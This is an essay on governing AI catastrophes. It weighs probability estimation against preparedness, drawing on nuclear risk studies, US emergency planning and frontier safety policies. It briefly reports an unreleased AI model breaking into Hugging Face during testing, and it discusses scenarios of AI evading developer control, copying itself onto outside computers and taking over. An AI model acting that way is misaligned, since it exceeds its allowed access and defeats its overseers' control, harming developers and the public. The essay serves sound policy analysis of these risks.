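# Preparedness versus prediction in governing AI catastrophes

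## Two ways to govern a catastrophe that has never happened

Governments have two broad ways to deal with an unprecedented catastrophe. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of each harmful outcome, and officials then rank the risks or set limits on them. In preparedness, agencies build the capacity to detect a catastrophe, respond to it and recover from it, without first estimating its probability. Preparedness grew up in American civil defence and emergency management, and planners later extended it to terrorism and pandemics, and more recently to artificial intelligence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *AI Emergency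 Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US federal unit that would forecast dangerous AI capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological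 or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The legislature set numerical thresholds for the harm but did not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material."

California's threshold of fifty casualties is low, within the range of a bad air crash. Zhang and colleagues use a similar threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they compare to a major natural disaster. The AI company OpenAI sets a far higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns events of at least that size, so California's figure is best read as a minimum.

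Four kinds of event dominate the discussion. In an AI-assisted biological attack, a model supplies knowledge or laboratory guidance that the attackers would otherwise lack. In a cyberattack on infrastructure, AI finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs power grids, hospitals or banks. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. In a seizure of power, a person or small group uses AI to take over a state, for example by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed.

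Of these four, SB 53 covers biological attack and loss of control. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so it would seem not to cover a blackout caused by hackers who steered a model at every step. Seizure of power does not appear in the legislature's findings, and a bloodless coup could succeed without crossing either the casualty or the property threshold.

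Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic risks from AI "novel and unprecedented", but smaller episodes have occurred. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Whether such episodes are evidence about the chance of a catastrophe depends on what a probability estimate must be based on.

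### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. With an uncertainty, they don't know this, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count.

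Insurance shows how grouping similar cases makes losses predictable. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar houses, and its records show that one in 500 burns each year. The insurer cannot tell which houses will burn, but it can expect about 20 fires a year. If the fires are independent, the count will stay between roughly 11 and 29 in nineteen years out of twenty. (The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5.) At $200,000 a fire, a premium of $400 a house covers the average year, and an added margin covers the worse ones. In Knight's terms, the insurer has turned its losses into a fixed cost without knowing the "real" chance that any particular house will burn on any particular day, a figure Knight doubted anyone could confidently assign.

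His example of uncertainty was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer's calculations give him only an estimate, and there are too few similar decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong.

Knight did not think the line between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. Cases range from a nearly uniform group of fire hazards to a nearly unique exercise of judgement, and anyone can form a class of cases by accepting a loose enough likeness between them. He also noticed that people facing a unique decision still form a probability and act on it. He wrote that for someone dealing with a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Both sides of the dispute over AI forecasting can therefore cite him. Sceptics can point to the lack of a group of similar cases, while forecasters can reply that a decision-maker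 with one irreversible choice will rely on some estimate of the odds and should make it carefully.

The later idea of deep uncertainty is broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes how a system works, the probability distributions for its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Knight's manufacturer lacks a record of similar decisions, but he and his rivals have much the same idea of how a factory makes money. Experts on AI often agree on less. Wasil and colleagues based their emergency scenarios on five assumptions, and acknowledged that researchers disagree about them. Among these were that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress sharply and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. A person who accepts all five and a person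 who rejects them are using different models of AI development. Averaging their probabilities of catastrophe would produce a number without anything like the insurer's fire records to support it.

### From civil defence to all-hazards planning

Cold War civil defence planners also had no past cases from which to predict a nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought one. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff traced what they did instead, and what became of it, in an essay that the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) published after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

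American civil defence began as a response to the bombing of cities in the Second World War and then to the prospect of nuclear attack. Its planners wanted the country to be able to keep fighting after a devastating strike, and later to rebuild. Herman Kahn, a civilian strategist, thought deterrence made such plans necessary, because an enemy would be deterred only if it believed that the United States was ready to wage a full-scale nuclear war. Being ready meant having concrete plans for both the war and the recovery. In Kahn's scenario method, planners wrote out a detailed course of events, simulated it, noted where the country's defences or supplies failed, and designed programmes to fix the weaknesses. A scenario had to be plausible and detailed enough to expose a weakness, but planners did not have to estimate its probability. Corporate strategists, environmental planners and public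 health officials later adopted the technique.

Emergency management developed alongside civil defence but began with more ordinary hazards, such as floods and fires. In the 1930s the federal government started to handle these more systematically, building levees and managing forests beforehand and declaring disasters afterwards to release money. The field grew in the 1960s and early 1970s after a run of destructive natural disasters, and in the 1970s it expanded to cover toxic spills, nuclear accidents and refugee crises. It was more loosely organised than civil defence, which followed a military chain of command. State and local governments did much of the planning, together with companies and charities. These planners borrowed scenarios and simulations from civil defence, and often quarrelled over whether to focus on nuclear war or on the floods and storms that were likely to come.

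President Carter's administration combined the two traditions when it founded the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979. The agency used all-hazards planning, which means building functions that are useful in many kinds of disaster. Earthquakes, industrial accidents and enemy attacks have different causes, but they all call for early warning, coordination among agencies, communication with a frightened public and an orderly recovery. An agency that builds these functions has less need to know which disaster will come next. The old dispute continued after the merger, and according to the SSRC essay, Democratic presidents tended to stress FEMA's work on natural disasters while Republican presidents stressed its civil defence role.

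After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, and its attention shifted towards terrorism. But the department kept the older term "all-hazards". Its secretary, Michael Chertoff, told Congress in 2005 that it was "an all-hazards Department", and its planning scenarios at the time included both an anthrax attack and an influenza pandemic.

### Five activities under one name

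In writing on AI, "preparedness" can mean nearly opposite things. Wasil and colleagues at one point define emergency preparedness as efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" emergencies. Zhang and colleagues use the word for measures that make catastrophes less likely, and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases (prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, recovery and reconstruction), so building codes and fire escapes would both fall in the first. Separating five activities makes the arguments easier to follow.

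| Activity | A city facing fires | A government facing an AI model that could copy itself onto outside computers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimating how many buildings will burn next year | Estimating when models will gain this ability, and how likely an escape is |
| Prevention | Requiring fire-resistant materials | Forbidding developers to train or run such a model without strong safeguards |
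| Preparedness | Building fire escapes and hydrants, training a brigade | Setting up a reporting line, training staff, settling who may order a shutdown |
| Response | Evacuating people and putting the fire out | Finding the copies and shutting them down |
| Recovery | Rehousing people and rebuilding | Cleaning or replacing compromised systems and restoring services |

Prevention lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while preparedness leaves that chance roughly unchanged but reduces the damage by improving response and recovery. The two sometimes overlap. For example, a monitoring system that catches a model escaping helps people respond to the escape, and it may also prevent the catastrophe that would have followed.

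The distinction matters for reading OpenAI's main safety policy, because the company named it the Preparedness Framework. It is a frontier safety policy, a developer's published plan linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Under the April 2025 version (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025), the company tests its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It counts as "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development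 until it has specified adequate ones.

In the table's terms, this is mostly prevention. OpenAI commits to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness at the Critical biological threshold, but this is one line beside an elaborate system for keeping dangerous models from release. The emphasis follows from how the company chooses which risks to track. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the policy, lists five criteria: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible without frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm that a competent emergency service could contain would fail the last of these. OpenAI has therefore selected the dangers against which a response after the event helps least.

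OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Some of the new measures in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) come closer to emergency response. When automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI kept using the thresholds in the meantime, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

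### Three positions

Some people argue that governments should estimate the probability of AI catastrophes, even roughly, because otherwise nobody can say which dangers deserve money or how much safety is enough. Others want governments to build the capacity to detect, respond to and recover from catastrophes now, because experts may still be arguing about the probabilities when an emergency arrives. A third group would put prevention first and keep the most dangerous systems from being built or released, because some AI catastrophes may leave no opportunity to respond. A government can do some of each, so the dispute is over which should take priority when money, staff and political attention are short.

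Evidence can inform much of the disagreement. The case for estimating depends on whether forecasters can give AI catastrophe a probability that stands up to testing, or whether their figures mostly reflect the assumptions they began with. Researchers can check whether preparedness plans worked in past hurricanes and pandemics. Responding to an AI catastrophe may also require equipment, trained people and legal powers that all-hazards agencies do not have, and it is unclear how much of this governments have built. If an AI system can copy itself across the world faster than officials can agree on who is in charge, even a well-rehearsed response may arrive too late.

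## The case for estimating probabilities

People who want governments to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes often criticize how developers manage risk now. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards if it finds them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody knows how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. A finance ministry with another $1 billion for public safety could spend it on vaccine stockpiles or on a team that responds to AI incidents. To choose, officials need a rough idea of how much harm each would prevent, which depends on how likely the harm is.

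Supporters of estimation also like numbers because other people can check them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. A reviewer can compare a model's prediction of a tenfold rise in damages with the next year's losses. Murray and colleagues accept that early estimates will be uncertain, and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

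### From hazards to expected loss

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with a list of hazards. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which begins with an initiating event and splits wherever a safeguard could work or fail. They give each branch a probability that assumes the earlier branches on its path have happened. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get the chance of reaching its end. They then estimate the loss at each end, multiply it by that chance, and add up the results to get the expected loss.

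Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance in any year that a hostile group uses AI to attack a country's power grid, a 10% chance that the attackers get into the control systems, and a 5% chance that the operators then fail to contain the damage, so that the blackout lasts for months.

| What happens | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group attacks but does not get in | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | Negligible | About zero |
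| It gets in, and operators limit the blackout | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9% | $1 billion | $19 million |
| It gets in, and the blackout lasts for months | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is about $1.02 billion a year, and 98% of it comes from an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate a branch probability when they have no record of the whole system failing. A fault tree starts with the failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose the long blackout happens only if the grid's main and backup control centres both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing on its own. If those failures are independent, there is a 1% chance that both happen. But if the centres run the same software, and there is a 4% chance that one flaw disables both, the total rises to about 5%, the figure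 in the table. An analyst who overlooked the shared flaw would underestimate the chance of a long blackout by a factor of about five.

One very uncertain input makes the whole estimate uncertain. If experts can say only that the chance of getting in is between 0.01 and 0.5, the chance of the long blackout is between 0.01% and 0.5% a year. The expected loss also varies fifty-fold, from about $100 million to $5.1 billion. The tree does at least show which input causes this wide range, so a government could pay for research on it.

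### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators developed the method on a large scale because they faced a catastrophe that had never happened. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but the report's only evidence of how unlikely one was came from a poll of experts. Later estimates of the odds varied widely. One contractor, with little operating data, could promise only that a reactor would suffer a major accident at most once every 500 years, while another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and Stephen Hanauer, an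 adviser at the commission, accused the company of using "fake probabilities".

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do better. He used fault trees, which Bell Labs had devised for the American missile programme ten years earlier. The work took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the project when it replaced the commission's regulatory arm. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the US expected to have by 1980, that meant about a one in 200 chance of a core melting each year.

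Rasmussen's team could not have got this figure by counting accidents. Commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, a melt rate above about 1.5% a year (3 divided by 200), and the team's estimate was 300 times lower. The team got the rest of its evidence from the trees, which it filled in with failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and estimates of operator and maintenance errors. It then calculated the consequences for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. It concluded that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. It put the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people.

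The comparison with meteorites appeared in an executive summary that drew heavy criticism, and the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but found their error bounds "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had claimed to be right within a factor of five. The panel's reasons included thin data and poor treatment of faults that disable several safety systems at once. It also noted that nobody can prove an event tree complete. Rasmussen's team had given no credit to operators who improvise during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant, because nobody knew how to quantify this, and that omission tended to make the probabilities too high. One panel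 member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

The nuclear industry was less critical of the study's central estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, so the study's defenders and critics agreed that it had understated its uncertainty.

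In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. But staff could still use the method to compare possible accidents or alternative designs, and the commission supported its wider use in regulation. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down after operator error worsened a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had named small coolant losses and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis's panel had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. According to Wellock, the accident restored the study's credibility, and probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role at the NRC.

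The ranking of dangers therefore proved more useful than the total. This suggests that estimating probabilities could help a government decide which AI risk to work on first, but may be less helpful for judging whether the overall risk is acceptable, because that requires an absolute number.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Several industries set absolute limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

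Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether AI developers should have similar limits. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They argued that a company that fixes its limit in advance has less room to talk itself into accepting a dangerous model and can allocate safety spending more consistently. But they also noted that estimates of AI risk were very unreliable and that a hard limit would reward companies for producing low ones. They therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose the model capabilities that should trigger safeguards, and then mainly test for those capabilities. The risk estimates would "inform" decisions without determining them.

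Developers have mostly adopted the second stage without the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says capability thresholds are still the usual way to decide what risk is acceptable, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for quantitative risk tolerance because its thresholds had no probabilities attached. Many companies also assess "marginal" risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes rival models already on the market, each new release can raise it. Ten releases that each add 10% to the existing risk would multiply it by 2.6, though each might look acceptable.

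### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The most detailed attempt to supply the missing probabilities comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray et al.) presents nine risk models, each for a particular attacker, target and type of attack. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

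Each risk model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step. They first used incident data, case studies and expert review to set all the values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

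They then asked how the values would change as AI improved, measuring the improvement with two tests of hacking skill. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what attackers could do with an AI able to solve tasks of a given difficulty, discussed their answers, and estimated again. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the ranges given and combined them to produce a range of possible yearly damages.

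In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. Damage rose much further when the researchers assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in the two tests. Between versions 3.7 and 4.5, Anthropic's Claude models had already gone from solving about 20% of the Cybench tasks to 60%, so the estimates for a stronger AI are probably more relevant now. AI did not consistently favour weak attackers over strong ones. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and their effects compound, so expected damage doubles if each rises by a fifth.

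The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts predicted less additional damage than the human ones and were more confident, which is worrying because they are meant to replace scarce experts. Neither test measured skill at deceiving people, although several of the attacks depend on it. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers had full use of an AI's dangerous capabilities, so the estimates don't account for developers' safeguards. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

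The damage in all nine scenarios is economic, and most are versions of crimes that already happen. Catastrophic risks are harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses much the same formula for biological attacks, dividing them into stages that begin with choosing an agent and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. AI that supplies missing knowledge raises the chance of getting through the first stage, and therefore the chance that the whole attack succeeds. AI has less effect on some later stages because they involve physical work, though laboratory automation is starting to change that. But the paper does not estimate how many attacks to expect or how many people each would kill, and expected loss cannot be calculated without both figures.

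Others have tried to make the uncertainty more manageable. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate times the average loss, and detailed scenarios help people think about both.

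Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on which method is best. One open problem is the shared flaw from the grid example. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be linked. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables linked to it. These can represent the links, but someone still has to estimate their strength. Jackson and colleagues also expect the no-AI baseline to become harder to establish as attackers adopt AI in ways that nobody records.

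Some critics doubt that more work will make AI risks predictable. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause, because new abilities can appear suddenly and failures can spread between connected systems. They still want regulators to have risk thresholds suited to complex systems. A supporter of estimation could reply that any threshold, however flexible, rests on some view of how likely the harm is.

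### Every budget implies odds

The same reply applies to preparedness, where it is probably the best argument for estimating probabilities. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for one, and any amount it chooses makes sense only for some probabilities.

Let p be the chance of the catastrophe in a given year, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss that a preparedness programme would avert, and C the programme's yearly cost. Without the programme, the expected loss is pL a year. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, so the programme saves prL. It is worth its cost if prL is greater than C, which means that p must be greater than

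p* = C/(rL).

Suppose the programme costs $200 million a year, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the programme would avert 10% of the damage. It would save $100 billion if the catastrophe happened, so p* is $200 million divided by $100 billion, or 0.2% a year. A government that funds or rejects the programme on value for money is implicitly judging whether the annual chance of catastrophe is at least one in 500.

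Governments rarely examine decisions not to act. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) points out that the White House office that reviews new regulations weighs the costs and benefits of what agencies propose to do, but not of their decisions to do nothing, which may matter more for catastrophic risks.

The American judge Richard Posner made a similar calculation in a talk about his book *Catastrophe*. As Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports, he valued the loss from a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, so he put the implied odds at one in 500,000 a year. He thought the real odds were much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little. His calculation assumes that the research would prevent the whole loss (r = 100%). If it prevented only a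 tenth of it, the implied odds would be one in 50,000 a year.

Reason raised a different objection, that Posner had counted too little of the spending. Intelligence work, military operations against terrorists and ordinary medical research also help to protect people from such an attack. The magazine guessed that including them would bring the implied odds to between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Those odds require counting between $100 billion and $1 trillion of yearly spending as prevention of one kind of attack, which seems generous, but it is fair to say that Posner left out relevant spending. The probability implied by a budget may also be only the minimum that officials believe. Officials who believe the chance is 5% may still spend just $200 million because the agency could not use more money well.

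Supporters of preparedness can reasonably reply that using the formula requires knowing only whether the probability of catastrophe is above p*. Someone who puts that probability at 1% a year and someone who puts it at 20% should both fund the programme. Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and official risk assessments might show whether the probability is above p* even if their exact figures are poor. The threshold is lower if the programme is also useful in ordinary emergencies. If the same team saves $100 million a year by dealing with routine cyberattacks, its net cost halves and p* falls to 0.1%. If it saves $200 million, it pays for itself whatever the probability of a catastrophe.

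Posner similarly claimed that cost-benefit analysis remains useful when the probabilities are only wide bounds. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agreed that the risks deserved more attention but thought that Posner's case rested on separate arguments for each risk and owed little to his general method. Wide bounds are enough to settle a decision only when both fall on the same side of p*. Parson describes how physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory tried to set an upper limit on the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. Depending on their assumptions, the limit ranged from one in 50,000 a year to one in 500 billion.

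The power-grid example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its range of 0.01% to 0.5% a year falls on both sides of the 0.2% break-even point. But the two calculations together show what the decision depends on. The chance of the long blackout reaches 0.2% when the chance of getting into the control systems is one in five, so officials could stop arguing about the probability of catastrophe and ask security testers whether a capable group would get in more often than that. (This assumes that the other two branches are right, and that no other kind of catastrophe would justify the programme.)

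The test also becomes less reliable when a government applies it to several catastrophes one at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe that passes the test on its own, because the value of averting one depends on what society does about the others. This should make little difference for a $200 million programme, but it could matter for measures that cost a noticeable share of national income.

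### How much loss would preparedness avert?

The break-even test moves some of the uncertainty from p to r. If r could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, then p* in the example could range from 2% down to 0.04% a year. This fifty-fold range is as wide as the one that made the probability of the blackout so hard to use.

In some ways r is easier to study than p. A government can time how long its staff take to notice a simulated attack and shut down the affected systems. It can also look at responses to earlier disasters. Rasmussen's team used records of evacuations in non-nuclear emergencies to estimate how well people would escape a radioactive cloud. A government can raise r by training people and buying equipment, whereas preparedness does little to change p.

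But to convert a measured response time into a share of losses averted, analysts need to know how fast the damage would grow, which for an unprecedented AI catastrophe is about as uncertain as its probability. Lewis's panel found that nobody could quantify how well operators would improvise in a reactor accident, even though engineers understood reactors well. Jackson and colleagues say that current methods cannot yet quantify how well AI safeguards work.

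To choose a single figure for r, officials must also have a view on how likely different catastrophes are relative to each other, because r is an average over them, weighted by how much each contributes to the expected loss. Suppose that a response team could avert 30% of the damage from an attack on infrastructure but none of the damage from a loss of control. If infrastructure attacks account for a third of the expected loss, r is 10% and p* is 0.2%. If they account for nine-tenths, r is 27% and p* falls to about 0.07%.

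## The case for preparing without probabilities

To use the break-even test, officials need at least a rough idea of how likely each catastrophe is compared with the others. Supporters of preparedness think governments can do much of their planning without even that. Planners assume a catastrophe has already begun and look for the people, equipment and legal powers that would be missing.

### Where insurance stops working

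Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argued that preparedness becomes prominent when a threat reaches the limits of what can be insured. Preparedness typically deals with potentially catastrophic events whose probability nobody can calculate, so planners study how vulnerable the country is now. Without a forecast, they can still count vaccine doses or check whether two agencies' radios work together.

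Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a book about global health emergencies, describes a 1999 meeting at which American biodefence experts agreed unanimously that smallpox was the main biological threat. The virus was deadly and contagious, and few Americans had protection because routine vaccination had ended in 1972. The experts did not think an attack was probable. Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, called the likelihood "small" but said an attack would be "a real catastrophe".

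Two years later, Henderson's research centre helped to run Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise in which twelve prominent figures, most of them former officials, spent two days discussing how to respond to a simulated smallpox attack. The designers examined 34 European outbreaks and used the transmission rate from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, though they did not think it was the most likely. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine, and no decision open to them could have averted disaster.

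The exercise had little value as a forecast, since the designers had built in the outcome. But it exposed problems that already existed. Officials could not quickly get medical information about an outbreak, and the players argued over whether the president should take control of the National Guard from the states. Those weaknesses would hamper the response to a mild outbreak as well as a severe one. The vaccine shortage is a more doubtful finding, because whether 12 million doses are enough depends on how fast the disease spreads.

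Past frequencies can mislead even when they exist. Health authorities had contained earlier Ebola outbreaks fairly easily, so at a crucial stage of the 2014–15 epidemic in West Africa they did not think of Ebola as a possible source of catastrophe. Lakoff thinks this partly explains why the epidemic grew so large. He makes the argument in *Unprepared*, and *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) summarises it.

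### Plausible AI emergencies

Wasil and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. Their scenarios, like Kahn's for nuclear war, only had to be plausible. Wasil and colleagues thought scientists might not agree about the dangers of AI until an emergency was very close, so a government that waited for agreement could start preparing too late.

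Wasil and colleagues wrote three main scenarios. In the first, a company loses control of a model that is rapidly speeding up AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. In the third, people find a way around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, they considered whether the US government would detect the threat, whether the warning would reach senior officials, and whether those officials could act in time.

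One gap they found was in the middle of that chain. A junior official might learn that a model had become very good at AI research and not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not see why this was a matter of national security. Closing that gap makes sense across a wide range of views about the odds of a catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues described one of their stories of an AI takeover as "quite unlikely" on its own.

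In two of the three scenarios, though, Wasil and colleagues found little for a response team to do, because a government cannot recall weights that a thief has copied or a company has published. For those cases, they recommended putting most of the effort into prevention, through stronger security at AI companies and controls on releasing weights.

### From 15 scenarios to 36 capabilities

A few scenarios can expose gaps, but they do not give a government a full list of what it needs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials tried to write such a list for disasters in general. They used capability-based planning, in which planners use a varied set of scenarios, rather than the most likely one, to work out what a government must be able to do.

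The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios, including a nuclear explosion, a major earthquake and a cyberattack. *Strengthening National Preparedness*, a government fact sheet from April 2005, said that they were not meant to be "exhaustive or predictive". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then listed every task that each scenario would require. After removing duplicates, it had more than 1,600 tasks. It picked about 300 as critical and grouped these into 36 capabilities. In the influenza scenario, for example, one capability was "mass prophylaxis", or getting preventive medicine to the whole affected population in time to save lives.

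The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed this work in July 2005 and found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in every type of emergency. DHS officials said about 80% of the tasks would be necessary in any scenario. One expert told GAO that the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September had required responders to combine five familiar routines, for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

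This overlap supports the idea behind all-hazards planning, and it is probably the best evidence for planning without probabilities.

### Testing plans against many futures

Fifteen scenarios are a tiny sample of what could happen. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed Robust Decision Making, a method for testing plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners look for actions today that would serve their interests across many futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

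*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. Decision-makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model many times, with different assumptions each time. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. Finally, the decision-makers compare ways of fixing those weaknesses, and they can repeat the cycle with an improved plan.

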